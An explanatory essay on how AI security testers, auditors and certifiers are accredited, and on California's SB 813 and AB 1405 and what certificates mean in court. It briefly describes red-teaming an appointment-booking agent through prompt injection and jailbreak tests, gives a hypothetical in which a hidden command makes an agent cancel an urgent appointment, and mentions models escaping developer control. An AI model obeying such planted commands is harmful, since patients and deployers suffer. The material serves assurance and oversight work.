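# Accrediting the firms that test AI security, and what their certificates mean for developers and deployers

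## Who tests, who certifies and who approves the certifier

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly pay outside firms to check it. Some of these firms attack a system to find its weak points, while others audit how a company runs its AI or issue certificates. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, calls this work third-party assessment. It warns that it remains very hard to build an evaluation that reliably measures what the assessor wants to measure. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put Britain's market for AI assurance at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024, with independent third parties a fairly small part of it. The roadmap also says that nobody can yet tell how good the services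 are. Lawmakers have therefore begun to ask who should approve these firms, and what a certificate from one of them should do for a company that is later sued.

A medical clinic that wants an AI agent to book its appointments will deal with most of the parties. A developer, which builds and supplies an AI model or system, sells the clinic access to a language model. The clinic is the deployer because it connects the model to its calendar and patient list, writes the agent's instructions and runs the agent on its website. Before launch, the developer or the clinic hires a security vendor to red-team the agent, which means attacking it with permission to find its weaknesses. The vendor's staff pose as patients and try to make the agent reveal a stranger's appointments or delete a day's bookings. They also hide commands inside ordinary-looking messages to see whether the agent follows them,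 a technique called prompt injection. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), distinguishes red-teaming from traditional testing by its use of the attacker's point of view.

The developer has hired a certifier, a company that examines the developer against a published standard and issues a certificate if it passes. An accreditation body has in turn examined the certifier. The patients have the most to lose, but they hired none of these people and will probably never see the paperwork.

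### Five documents that look alike

The clinic's manager could easily end up with official-looking papers that come from different people and concern different things, and treat them all as proof that the agent is safe.

| Document | Who issues it | What the issuer states | What or whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | Security vendor or laboratory | We did these things to it, and this happened | The version tested |
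| Audit report | AI auditor | We compared it with these criteria and found this | The system, or the controls around it |
| Certificate | Certifier | It meets this standard | A product, process, person or organisation |
| Accreditation | Accreditation body | This body is competent and impartial in these named activities | The certifier, laboratory or inspector |
| Register entry | Keeper of the register | This name met our conditions for entry | The person or firm on the list |

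A test report has the narrowest scope, and accreditation bodies are strict about keeping it that way. *42.1 Question on Reporting*, from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, deals with a laboratory that printed the tested product's unique serial number in its report but left out a sentence required by the laboratory standard, stating that the results relate only to the items tested. The customer cannot waive that sentence, even in writing, because a reader might then apply the results to other items or mistake the report for a product certification. This limit matters more for AI than for machine parts. The developer may update the model next month, and the clinic may rewrite the agent's instructions or let it take payments. After any of these changes, patients are using a different system from the one the vendor attacked.

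A certificate is one possible outcome of an audit. An auditor can list failings without passing or failing anyone, but a certifier has to reach a verdict. *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. So the first things to ask about any certificate are which requirements were met and exactly what met them.

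Accreditation is one level above testing and certification. *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), reproduces the definition in the standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020. It defines accreditation as a third party's attestation about a "conformity assessment body" (any body that tests, inspects or certifies), formally demonstrating "its competence, impartiality and consistent operation in performing specific conformity assessment activities". Accreditation covers only those specific activities, a limit that matters in the case of a British security firm discussed later. *What's the difference between accreditation and certification?*, from JASANZ, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand, explains the levels with the example of a dairy farm. A farm that wants its milk certified looks for a certifier accredited by JASANZ,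 which does not certify the milk itself.

Registration is the hardest of the five to interpret, because its meaning depends on what the keeper of the register checks before adding a name. For a regulated profession such as dentistry, the UK government explains, an authority first assesses the person's skills and experience against professional standards. Another register might require only a form and a fee. Registers can also record sanctions. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service's *Organisations under sanction* (2026), which is updated weekly, names bodies that have lost their accreditation in the past twelve months. The October edition included a testing laboratory in Ilkeston and a dust-extraction firm in Dunston. Customers can use the list to find out about a loss of accreditation that a certifier's or laboratory's framed certificate would not show.

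### The chain above the certifier

ISO writes standards and certifies nobody. Together with its sister organisation for electrical standards, the IEC, it publishes a numbered family of rules for the bodies that do the checking, and accreditation bodies apply those rules to applicants. UKAS's *Gain accreditation* sets out which rules go with which activity:

- ISO/IEC 17025 is for laboratories that test or calibrate.
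- ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies. ISO (2026) defines inspection as examining an item, which may be a process or a service, and determining whether it conforms with requirements.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for certifiers of management systems, that is, of the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation runs some part of its business.
- ISO/IEC 17065 is for certifiers of products, processes and services. A new edition is close: DIN (2026), the German standards institute, took comments on the final draft until 28 October 2026.

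Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, which covers their competence, consistency and impartiality in the same way, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17011 Accreditations*. ANAB is the main American accreditation body, and UKAS is the British one. Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work through a set of agreements, so a certificate issued under one body carries weight abroad, although no world regulator oversees them. Two international associations, IAF and ILAC, ran those agreements until a single successor, Global ACI, took over on 1 January 2026, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*. Buyers will still see the old IAF and ILAC marks for some time, because they are not expected to be retired until January 2029 or later.

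The chain already operates for one AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. Certifiers can seek accreditation under 17021-1 to certify against it. In September 2025 UKAS had seven certifiers near the end of that process and twelve more behind them, and was sending assessors to watch certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. By March 2026 BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, had announced that the American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies had all accredited it to certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

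Suppose the clinic's developer holds such a certificate from BSI. UKAS has accredited BSI, and BSI has certified the developer's routines for managing AI. Both the accreditation and the certificate can be valid even if none of the three organisations has ever tested the booking agent by attacking it.

### Where a red-teaming firm belongs

The security vendor did attack the agent, but none of the ISO/IEC standards that an accreditation body could apply to the vendor fits well.

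The laboratory standard seems the closest fit for red teaming, which is a kind of testing, but a laboratory is accredited only for specific methods. NCC Group, a large British security firm, is an accredited laboratory. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the firm lists several National Cyber Security Centre evaluation schemes and a few technical specifications for 5G network equipment, identified by version number. If the 5G specifications change, the accreditation extends only to editorial amendments. The schedule does not mention AI. NCC Group could truthfully call itself an accredited testing laboratory while red-teaming the clinic's agent, but the accreditation would have no bearing on that job. More fundamentally, laboratory accreditation works best when a second laboratory could repeat the method and get the same result, whereas a good red team changes its method partway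 through as it learns from each attack.

Inspection leaves more room, and the US government has used it for a related problem, the security of cloud services. FedRAMP, the federal programme that clears cloud computing services for use by government agencies, relies on outside assessors. It will consider recognising an assessor only after the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA) has accredited it, partly against ISO/IEC 17020. Companies should expect accreditation to take at least a year. The accredited teams include penetration testers, who break into computer systems with permission, much as red teams attack AI. Proposed FedRAMP rules would require each tester to show two years' experience and a recognised qualification, and to pass a practical examination on a live network of several servers. The proposal also specifies training in six mandatory lines of attack, such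 as from one customer of the cloud service to another. This list gives the inspector something definite to check against, but there is no agreed equivalent for a booking agent that takes instructions in plain English.

FedRAMP's experience also suggests that accreditation does not guarantee good work. FedRAMP said it made the proposal because recognised assessors kept submitting work with poor documentation and inaccurate or incomplete testing, so packages went back several times. It published no count, and a buyer of assessments may have its own idea of what counts as poor work, but these firms had already passed A2LA's assessment. The current rules from FedRAMP (2026) make a complete set of documents at first submission a performance standard.

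The two standards for certifiers fit red-teaming worst. A certifier under 17021-1 assesses management, which red teams mostly ignore. A certifier under 17065 could use a red team's findings when deciding whether to certify a product, but making that decision is a separate job that red teams are seldom asked to do. Red teams also often advise on fixing the vulnerabilities they find, which is hard to reconcile with independence. In its own assessments, FedRAMP now lets assessors give general guidance as long as it does not improperly influence the process. Assessors report their findings but no longer recommend whether the service should pass, because FedRAMP makes that decision itself.

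Standards writers are working to fill this gap. A general specification for testing AI came out in November 2025, and its catalogue entry (ISO, 2025) lists a separate part of the series on red teaming. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, is helping to draft ISO/IEC 42007, on how to assess whether AI systems conform to requirements. In 2025 the UK government decided that accrediting AI assurance firms themselves was premature, because their services vary too much for one set of requirements. It was nearly as doubtful about certifying their methods, because best practice is still changing and a certificate could suggest a consensus that does not exist. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an older scheme for security products, it took six months to a year on average, and developers now often replace a model sooner than that. The government therefore chose to start with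 the people who do assurance work, through a code of ethics and a skills framework, and perhaps later a professional certificate or register, with auditors as a possible first group.

Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that CREST, an international non-profit whose members are security firms, has already opened its own scheme for firms that test generative AI. CREST calls this accreditation too. That is fair in ordinary use, but a buyer may therefore see the word used for approval by an industry body as well as by a body such as UKAS or ANAB.

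### What a certificate can do in law

Suppose a hidden command in a message makes the agent cancel a patient's urgent appointment. She goes untreated, gets worse, and sues the developer and the clinic. Her claim would ordinarily be for negligence. She must prove that a defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care, took less care than a reasonable person in its position would have taken, and so caused harm of a kind the law compensates. Normally, she must show that each of these is more likely than not.

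A developer may need a certificate to sell its product, long before any lawsuit. ISO notes that certification is a legal or contractual requirement in some industries. If a statute requires it, the developer may not supply the product without it; if only a contract does, a developer without it has breached that contract. A government can also require that the assessor be recognised. FedRAMP (2026) must refuse attestations from any assessor it has not recognised, so a cloud company that hires one pays for a report it cannot use there. After revoking an assessor's recognition twice, FedRAMP can never restore it. Meeting these requirements does not settle whether a developer was careful, so one that holds every certificate the law demands can still lose a lawsuit brought by a patient.

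A legislature can go further and set the certificate's effect in court by statute, through either a rebuttable presumption or an affirmative defence. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court must conclude that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the patient produces evidence that it did not. How much this helps the developer depends on how much evidence the statute requires from her. Under an affirmative defence, the developer must prove that it held a valid certificate and met any other conditions in the statute. If it does, the patient loses, even if she has shown carelessness and injury. The two are easy to confuse in a news report about a "safe harbour", but they can produce opposite results on the same facts.

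Without any such statute, the certificate can still be evidence. The developer's lawyer can show it to the court as a sign of care, and the judge or jury will weigh it alongside the other evidence. But if the security vendor's report warned about hidden commands and the developer shipped the model anyway, the patient's lawyer can use that report against the developer.

A certificate may also have no legal effect. It may concern the wrong thing, such as the security of the developer's offices or a product the clinic never bought. It may have helped win the clinic's business but be irrelevant to the dispute. Its effect can also differ between defendants. A statute that gives the certified developer a defence does not give one to the clinic that wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the calendar, unless it provides otherwise.

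## California's 2025 proposal: certified security vendors and protection from lawsuits

The spring 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have made a certificate an affirmative defence, so that a company could defeat an injured person's claim by producing one. The private bodies that issued these certificates would also have certified the security vendors who test AI systems. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in February as a measure on how long occupational therapists keep patient records, then replaced the whole text with a scheme for AI on 26 March. Legislators removed both the protection from lawsuits and the certification of vendors before the governor signed the bill in September 2026. Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported in October 2025 that Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, expected similar bills in other states.

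### Private certifiers with a public licence

California's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), as it stood on 26 March, would require the state's Attorney General to designate one or more private bodies as "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", or MROs. Any organisation could apply for a three-year designation, and could apply again when it expired. The Attorney General would consider the applicant's staff, its independence from the AI industry, the part of the industry it meant to serve and the quality of its plan, and decide whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". The bill defined neither that phrase nor the "heightened care" that developers were supposed to take.

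The Attorney General would have done roughly the job that UKAS or ANAB does for ordinary certifiers. The MRO would have had a much wider job than an ordinary certifier, writing its own standards, certifying that developers and security vendors met them, and withdrawing certification from models that fell short.

The bill defined a security vendor as a third party that an MRO or a developer engages to evaluate the safety and security of an AI model or application "through processes that include red teaming, risk detection, and risk mitigation". The definition did not cover vendors engaged by deployers, so the firm that the clinic hired to attack its booking agent would not have been a security vendor, although it would have been if the developer had hired it for the same work. The definition also included risk mitigation, so a vendor could help fix the weaknesses it was supposed to report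 on impartially.

Most of the detail was left to the plan that each applicant had to submit. It had to set out how the MRO would:

- audit models and applications to verify that the developer had taken heightened care and followed best practice, before and after release;
- deal with certain high-impact risks, namely cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape the developer's control;
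- get developers to disclose the risks they had detected, their incidents and their remedies;
- fix the scope and duration of a certificate, including the size of update that would require a new one;
- collect data for public reports without exposing trade secrets or creating antitrust problems;
- use security vendors, if it meant to use any, with "a method of certifying and training vendors" to evaluate accurately;
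- protect whistleblowers at certified developers;
- correct failures that came to light after certification;
- report on the social risks and benefits that its audits identified;
- work with federal authorities and those of other states.

Each MRO would decide how large an update required a new certificate and what standards vendors had to meet. The bill set no examination, minimum experience or qualification for vendors, while FedRAMP's proposal for cloud assessors had all three. An MRO could train a vendor, certify it and then rely on its findings. A developer could get its model certified without using a certified vendor, unless the MRO's plan required one. The bill did not say whether a vendor's own certificate would have any effect in court.

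The Attorney General could not modify an applicant's plan, and so had to accept it as written or reject the applicant. It was doubtful whether the Attorney General could reject an applicant if nobody better applied, because the bill said that the Attorney General "shall designate one or more MROs". Once designated, an MRO would audit itself every year on the make-up of its board, its resources, its funding and the role it gave to civil society, and send the Attorney General the results.

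The Attorney General could revoke a designation on any of five grounds:

- The plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The MRO systematically failed to follow it.
- A material change compromised the MRO's independence from the AI industry.
- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
- A model or application that it had certified caused significant harm.

The bill had no rule for certificates issued by an MRO that later lost its designation. An opponent of the bill could also object that the first ground for revocation didn't cover an MRO whose plan was misleading but not "materially" so, and that the second didn't cover one that broke its plan only occasionally.

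### The fleet with known faults

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 29 April, contains an example that shows how far the defence reached. A developer obtains certification for an AI driving application and sells it to a company with a fleet of vehicles. The company notices serious safety problems with the application and puts the vehicles on public streets anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and the family sues both companies. The case would go like this:

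1. The family proves negligence. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through want of ordinary care, and the fleet company knew about the faults.
2. The defendants prove that an MRO had certified the application and that the certificate was in force when the pedestrian was hit.
3. The family can now win only by showing intentional misconduct, which the committee called "an extremely high bar". Knowing that a car is unsafe is different from meaning to kill somebody with it.
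4. If the family cannot show intent, it recovers nothing from either company.

The MRO that certified the application would at worst lose its designation. The committee could think of only one other party the family might pursue, the Attorney General who had designated the MRO.

The defence applied to "a civil action" over injury or damage caused by a certified AI model or application, and the section did not limit who could use it. The committee therefore read it as covering the developer and "any deployer or end user", even a negligent one. The March text did not mention deployers, and the audits it described concerned the care taken by developers, so the fleet company would have received full protection although nobody had checked how it chose, maintained or supervised its vehicles. Likewise, the clinic could have bought a certified model, given it careless instructions and access to the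 wrong patient files, and relied on the model's certificate if the model injured someone.

This would also have changed a deployer's incentive to look for faults. Under ordinary negligence law, a fleet company has a reason to look, since a court may hold it responsible for faults it should have found. The committee argued that a company with a certificate would do better not to look, because evidence that it knew of a danger might help to prove intent.

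The certificate had to be in force when the injury occurred, regardless of when the careless act took place. A developer that was careless in January and obtained certification in June would have had the defence for an accident in July. A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity gave the committee a more dramatic example, in which an armed AI drone accidentally brings down a passenger aircraft. The coalition wrote that the developer would keep its protection even if the Attorney General was already taking action against the MRO and the MRO had begun to decertify the developer.

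The defence was limited by intent and also by type of claim, covering only claims for personal injury and property damage. If the booking agent had disclosed a patient's records to a stranger without causing either kind of harm, the patient could still have sued.

All of this assumes that MROs would certify models and applications, but the draft directed them to certify "developers and security vendors" and to decertify models and applications. The committee could not tell which of these a certificate was meant to cover.

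### Legal protection in exchange for safety work

Fathom argued that because the scheme was voluntary, developers would want something in return for paying for audits, reporting their incidents to an outsider and carrying out whatever remedies the MRO prescribed. In comments to a state working group on frontier models, it described MROs as a way for developers to adopt voluntary standards in exchange for incentives. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, told Axios that the result would be "a system of less risk than the industry standard", although some risk would remain. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had become a fellow at Fathom, helped devise the idea.

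Scholars supported the bill for a somewhat different reason. In an open letter of 17 April 2025 that Fathom (2025) published, they argued that ordinary government agencies would find advanced AI hard to regulate because nobody can forecast what it will be able to do or when. They said independent experts could write strong standards and revise them quickly while still answering to the state. A voluntary scheme could also attract people who had disagreed about a compulsory one. According to Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025), the signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the policy analyst Sam Hammond. Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* noted that Hammond had been an early critic of SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. It would have imposed safety duties on developers of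 powerful models and set up a state body to oversee them.

Pillsbury, a law firm, called the proposed protection from lawsuits a "certification shield" and suggested that companies build certification into their legal defence planning and their insurance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee questioned whether developers needed such a large incentive, since a respected certificate might be worth getting for the trust it would earn from deployers, consumers and government buyers.

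Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people and so have a stake in lawsuits, made what seems to be the hardest objection to answer. Courts already decide whether a company acted reasonably, and a company may already argue that it met a good industry standard. A developer certified under sound MRO standards could therefore show the court that they were sound and would often win, and the group saw no reason why an injured person should lose because of poor ones. On this argument, the defence changes the result mainly in cases where a court would otherwise have found the certified company careless. Fathom's side could reply that lawsuits are expensive even for defendants who win, and that uncertainty about standards of care discourages investment. Those problems are real, but the defence is a blunt way to reduce them because it also ends the claims of people with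 good cases.

The CITED coalition also objected to handing a government function to private firms with so little direction. It proposed that the legislature instead regulate AI developers as it does the makers of other products that can do substantial harm. The committee itself compared SB 813 with SB 1047, which would have set a floor for safety. It saw SB 813 as setting a ceiling, because a developer had no legal reason to do more than its MRO required.

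Industry's opposition is more surprising, since the bill would have shielded its members. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to build on the work of ISO and ANSI, and pointed out that the state's air-quality board and motor vehicles department had done this successfully. It also worried that MROs would leave out people with practical knowledge of how companies test their products. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the Attorney General's office had the technical expertise to choose MROs. The Chamber also asked what "significant harm", "heightened care" and "viability and rigor" meant, and what objective criteria could replace them. Both groups seem to have cared at least as much about who would write the standards as about the protection the bill offered.

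Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to become MROs. The CITED coalition wondered whether anyone else in the United States would qualify. An organisation can propose a scheme in good faith and hope to work in it, and Fathom describes itself as a nonprofit funded by philanthropy. But the bill required the Attorney General to designate at least one MRO. If few organisations qualified, it could have given a single private body, possibly its own sponsor, the power to block negligence claims.

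Having more MROs would have created pressure to lower standards. The legislature's draft findings predicted "a race to the top for transparency and safety", with developers seeking the most respected certificate, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted that MROs would lower their standards to win clients. The outcome depends on why developers want a certificate. A developer that wants to impress hospitals has reason to choose a strict MRO, but one that wants protection from lawsuits does not, because a certificate from the most lenient MRO would have given the same defence as one from the strictest. The legal protection therefore worked against the race to the top that the bill's findings predicted. The Attorney General could revoke a lax MRO's designation, but the bill provided no way to monitor MROs beyond their annual reports and their audits of themselves.

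### From a defence to a presumption

McNerney agreed to amendments, and the committee voted 10–0 for the bill on that basis. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the successive texts, which changed as follows:

| Date of text | Who designates certifiers | Effect of a certificate in court | Security vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Attorney General | Affirmative defence for any defendant | MROs certify them |
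| 1 May 2025 | Attorney General | Rebuttable presumption for developers | MROs "ensure" their care; plans still provide for certifying them |
| 5 January 2026 | State commission | None stated | As in May, with IVOs in place of MROs |
| 16 June 2026 | State agency | None stated | No longer in the bill |

Under the May text, a court would presume that a developer had exercised reasonable care if its model or application was certified by an MRO at the time of the injury. The plaintiff could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary" to it. The presumption applied only in lawsuits against a developer.

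This would have let the pedestrian's family sue the fleet company for ordinary negligence based on what the company knew, because the company would have had no special protection. In suing the developer, the family would have started with the presumption against it. It could have tried to rebut the presumption with evidence, perhaps from the fleet company's records, that the faults existed and that a careful developer would have found them.

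The presumption had come to give developers only a small advantage, because a plaintiff in a negligence case must prove lack of care anyway. A plaintiff with enough evidence to win would normally have enough to rebut the presumption. It would have mattered most where the plaintiff had a clear injury but little information about how the developer worked. That could be common with AI, since developers hold most of the relevant records. The Senate Appropriations Committee's staff thought the presumption might encourage lawsuits that people would not otherwise have brought, though it is hard to see why a rule favouring defendants would do that. Their concern that it would make trials more complicated is more plausible. They put the staff cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500.

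The amendments also restricted MRO certification to particular models and applications, removing people and companies, but this only partly ended the certification of security vendors. The MRO's main duty changed from certifying that vendors exercised care to ensuring that they did. However, the plan still had to include a method of certifying and training vendors, and the MRO's annual report still had to cover "developer and security vendor certifications". Each MRO would therefore have continued to approve vendors, under a system it devised itself.

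The Attorney General also gained some control. The Attorney General still could not modify a plan, but now had to adopt regulations setting minimum requirements for all plans. Other regulations would address conflicts of interest and require MROs to report on their boards, donors and income from certification. These changes partly answered the complaint that the state could only approve or reject a plan.

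On 23 May 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill, which stopped it for the year. By October Freedman had told Axios that a refined version would return in 2026 with a different type of legal protection.

### A commission, and no protection in court

In the version of 5 January 2026, McNerney removed the presumption without replacing it, so a certificate would have had only whatever weight a court chose to give it as evidence. Consumer Attorneys of California had recommended this treatment in April 2025.

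The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis dated 23 January, still discusses what the rebuttable presumption might cost the courts, although the presumption had been removed from the bill's text more than two weeks earlier. The passage is left over from the Appropriations Committee's analysis of May 2025, so readers of the official papers could easily miss the removal.

A California AI Standards and Safety Commission would take over the Attorney General's role in choosing certifiers, now called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Governor would appoint most of its members, including people with knowledge of frontier AI and smaller AI ventures, and representatives of civil society, workers and research institutions. The Attorney General and the state's director of emergency services would also have seats. Members could not work for an AI developer or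 deployer, or take a job with an IVO within a year of leaving the commission. They also could not own shares, except through a fund, in any company that did a significant part of its business in AI development. These rules addressed the Chamber's doubts about expertise and the wider worry about capture by industry.

The requirements for applicants' plans became stricter. Applicants had to propose a definition of acceptable risk for each risk they meant to verify, with measurable indicators, target levels and a method of checking them over time. They also had to show how they would watch for dangers that arose when somebody fine-tuned or modified a certified model. The commission could refuse a plan but, like the Attorney General before it, could not modify one, so each IVO would still have worked to a definition of acceptable risk that it had proposed itself.

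The January text defined deployers, who were absent from the March 2025 draft, and gave them obligations if they took part. They would have to disclose risks and incidents to the IVO, which had to ensure that both deployers and developers took heightened care. Deployers could expect no protection in return, whereas the March 2025 draft could have given them full protection without any scrutiny. The definition of a security vendor hardly changed. "IVO" replaced "MRO", and the definition still excluded a firm hired only by a deployer.

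Without the protection from lawsuits, it was again unclear why a developer would volunteer. In its letter in the California Senate Rules Committee analysis, Fathom still referred to "legal risk mitigation" and compared IVOs with the private bodies behind accounting standards and green-building certificates. TechNet complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives". The commission could recommend requirements for the state's AI purchases, which might have given companies that sell to the state a reason to seek verification. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 on 27 January.

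For the next few months, SB 813 provided for certifying security vendors but gave nobody a defence. That arrangement ended after Sen. Jerry McNerney partnered with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had a separate bill on AI auditors, AB 1405. His office announced in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* that they would amend the two bills to work together. The text of 16 June 2026 replaced security vendors with AI auditors and dropped the plans in which IVOs would have explained how they trained and certified vendors. The bill had mentioned red teaming only in its definition of a security vendor, so this change removed red teaming too. Neither vendor certification nor the presumption returned in the final act, which McNerney's office describes as a voluntary framework for IVOs.

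## California's 2026 laws: registered auditors and designated verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a public register that anyone selling a particular kind of AI audit will have to join. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), a title now reserved for those with proven expertise in judging AI risks. The Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

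No firm is a registered auditor or designated verifier yet. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, and the register may not open until two years after that. Buyers therefore have reason to doubt any firm that calls itself a "California-registered AI auditor" in December 2026.

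| | Registered AI auditor (AB 1405) | Designated IVO (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's deadline | Open the register by 1 January 2029 | Write the criteria and procedures by 1 January 2028 |
| Who needs the status | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" | Nobody, but an auditor may apply |
| What the firm provides | Information about itself and an annual fee | Evidence of competence, methods and independence |
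| How the firm can lose it | Removal, after notice and a chance to put things right | Suspension or termination, under procedures still to be written |

### What a verifier has to show

The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves the agency to design most of the scheme. Applicants must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and any documents the agency needs to check the application. In judging competence, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system "in operation" and whether it has people with sufficient technical expertise. The act sets no examination or minimum experience, so the agency will decide how much expertise is sufficient.

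January 2028 is the deadline for the criteria and procedures for designating IVOs. The agency has no duty to designate any, by then or later. *In The News*, a page from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, carries a report that mistakenly gives January 2028 as the deadline for the state to certify IVOs.

An IVO must be independent of the company it assesses in its operations and management, and must reach its conclusions free of that company's control. It may charge the company reasonable market rates, but may not accept terms that make any payment, or its size, depend on the result, such as a bonus for a good report. However, a developer that dislikes this year's report can still hire a different IVO next year, so an IVO that wants repeat business has an incentive to please the developer.

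An assessor can depend on a developer for more than payment. The same news report describes an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, into an OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share models. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI, and worked with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. The rule on payment would not clearly forbid this, since free access need not depend on the findings. The agency would have to decide whether such help affects an assessor's judgement and whether a small non-profit could do the work without it.

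The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The procedures must take account of departures from appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Cybersecurity matters because an IVO's files may describe exactly how to break a client's model. The March 2025 draft made significant harm caused by a certified model a ground for revocation, but the current list omits it, so an IVO whose clients keep having accidents would lose its designation only if the accidents revealed one of the listed failings.

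Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. It must summarise its standards and methods and describe any relevant changes in its governance, its funding or the information in its application. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. It does not have to name the companies it assessed or disclose what it found, so even several years of reports may not show whether the assessments made any AI system safer.

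Under the 16 June 2026 version of the bill, a seven-member commission would have written a minimum compliance standard and a tougher "advanced safety standard" for IVOs to apply, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The enacted law has neither the commission nor the standards. The agency must instead look at existing standards and hear from working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The act doesn't mention certificates. An IVO could presumably issue one, but a buyer would have to find out what the IVO had measured and what it took to pass.

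### Getting on the register, and staying on it

Registration under *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) mostly requires disclosure. An auditor gives the agency its business name and contact details, the California laws under which it conducts covered audits, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It also supplies a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. It may redact trade secrets from the procedure. The agency publishes all this with a statement that registration is not a state recommendation or endorsement, and the auditor must correct the information within 90 days if it materially changes.

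The act does not require the agency to test an auditor's skill before issuing a registration number, so registration is much closer to filing a form and paying a fee than to getting a dental license. The auditor must staff each audit with people who collectively have the right knowledge and skills, but the auditor decides whether they do, at least until somebody complains. Because the number must appear on all advertising for covered audits, some customers will probably mistake it for a mark of quality.

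The act is more demanding about the audit itself. The auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards suited to the system, "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and give the client a report that contains:

- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results, with the documents needed to support them;
- for each deficiency, measures that would reasonably address it, where appropriate;
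- whether the client has put its own internal safety standards into practice and followed them, so far as they fall within the audit's scope;
- the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access;
- a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the act.

The item on limitations may be the most useful. A developer that refuses to let the auditor see its incident records can still get a report, but the auditor has to record the gap. The report goes only to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the agency. The clinic that buys a model will therefore see the developer's report only if the developer chooses to share it or the contract requires it. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years.

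The 12-month rule for former employees covers only audits of parts of the business in which they had a material role. If an engineer who built a developer's safety filter leaves in March 2029 to join an auditor, the auditor may not assign her to audit that filter until March 2030. It may assign her colleagues to the filter, or assign her to parts of the business in which she had no material role. People moving from an auditor to a client face even fewer restrictions. They may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while they are working on its audit, but they may accept one the day after the audit ends. The 2025 version made them wait 12 months.

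Any individual can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. An auditor may not stop its employees from reporting it, or retaliate against them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the act. The agency keeps each report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward. It may investigate but doesn't have to. A violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

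These sanctions apply only to registered auditors. A firm that sells covered audits without registering breaks the law, but AB 1405 sets no fine for it, and the misconduct reports cover only registered auditors. The state would have to pursue the firm under some other law.

Licensed accountants must register and keep records like other auditors, but the act treats them as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's rules, including the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has violated the act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This arrangement makes sense for checking whether a company followed its own procedures, because accountants do that kind of work all the time and the Board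 has real power over people who need its licence to work. But it is less suitable for deciding whether a filter can withstand a determined attacker. For that, an accountancy firm would need to hire people who know how to attack filters, as its professional duty of competence should require.

### Does a jailbreak test count?

All of this depends on whether the work is a covered AI audit. The act defines one as an audit of the controls and procedures that a company has set up internally for its AI, if these are "necessary for compliance with state law". A security vendor needs to know whether this includes a voluntary jailbreak test, in which the vendor writes messages designed to make a model ignore its restrictions.

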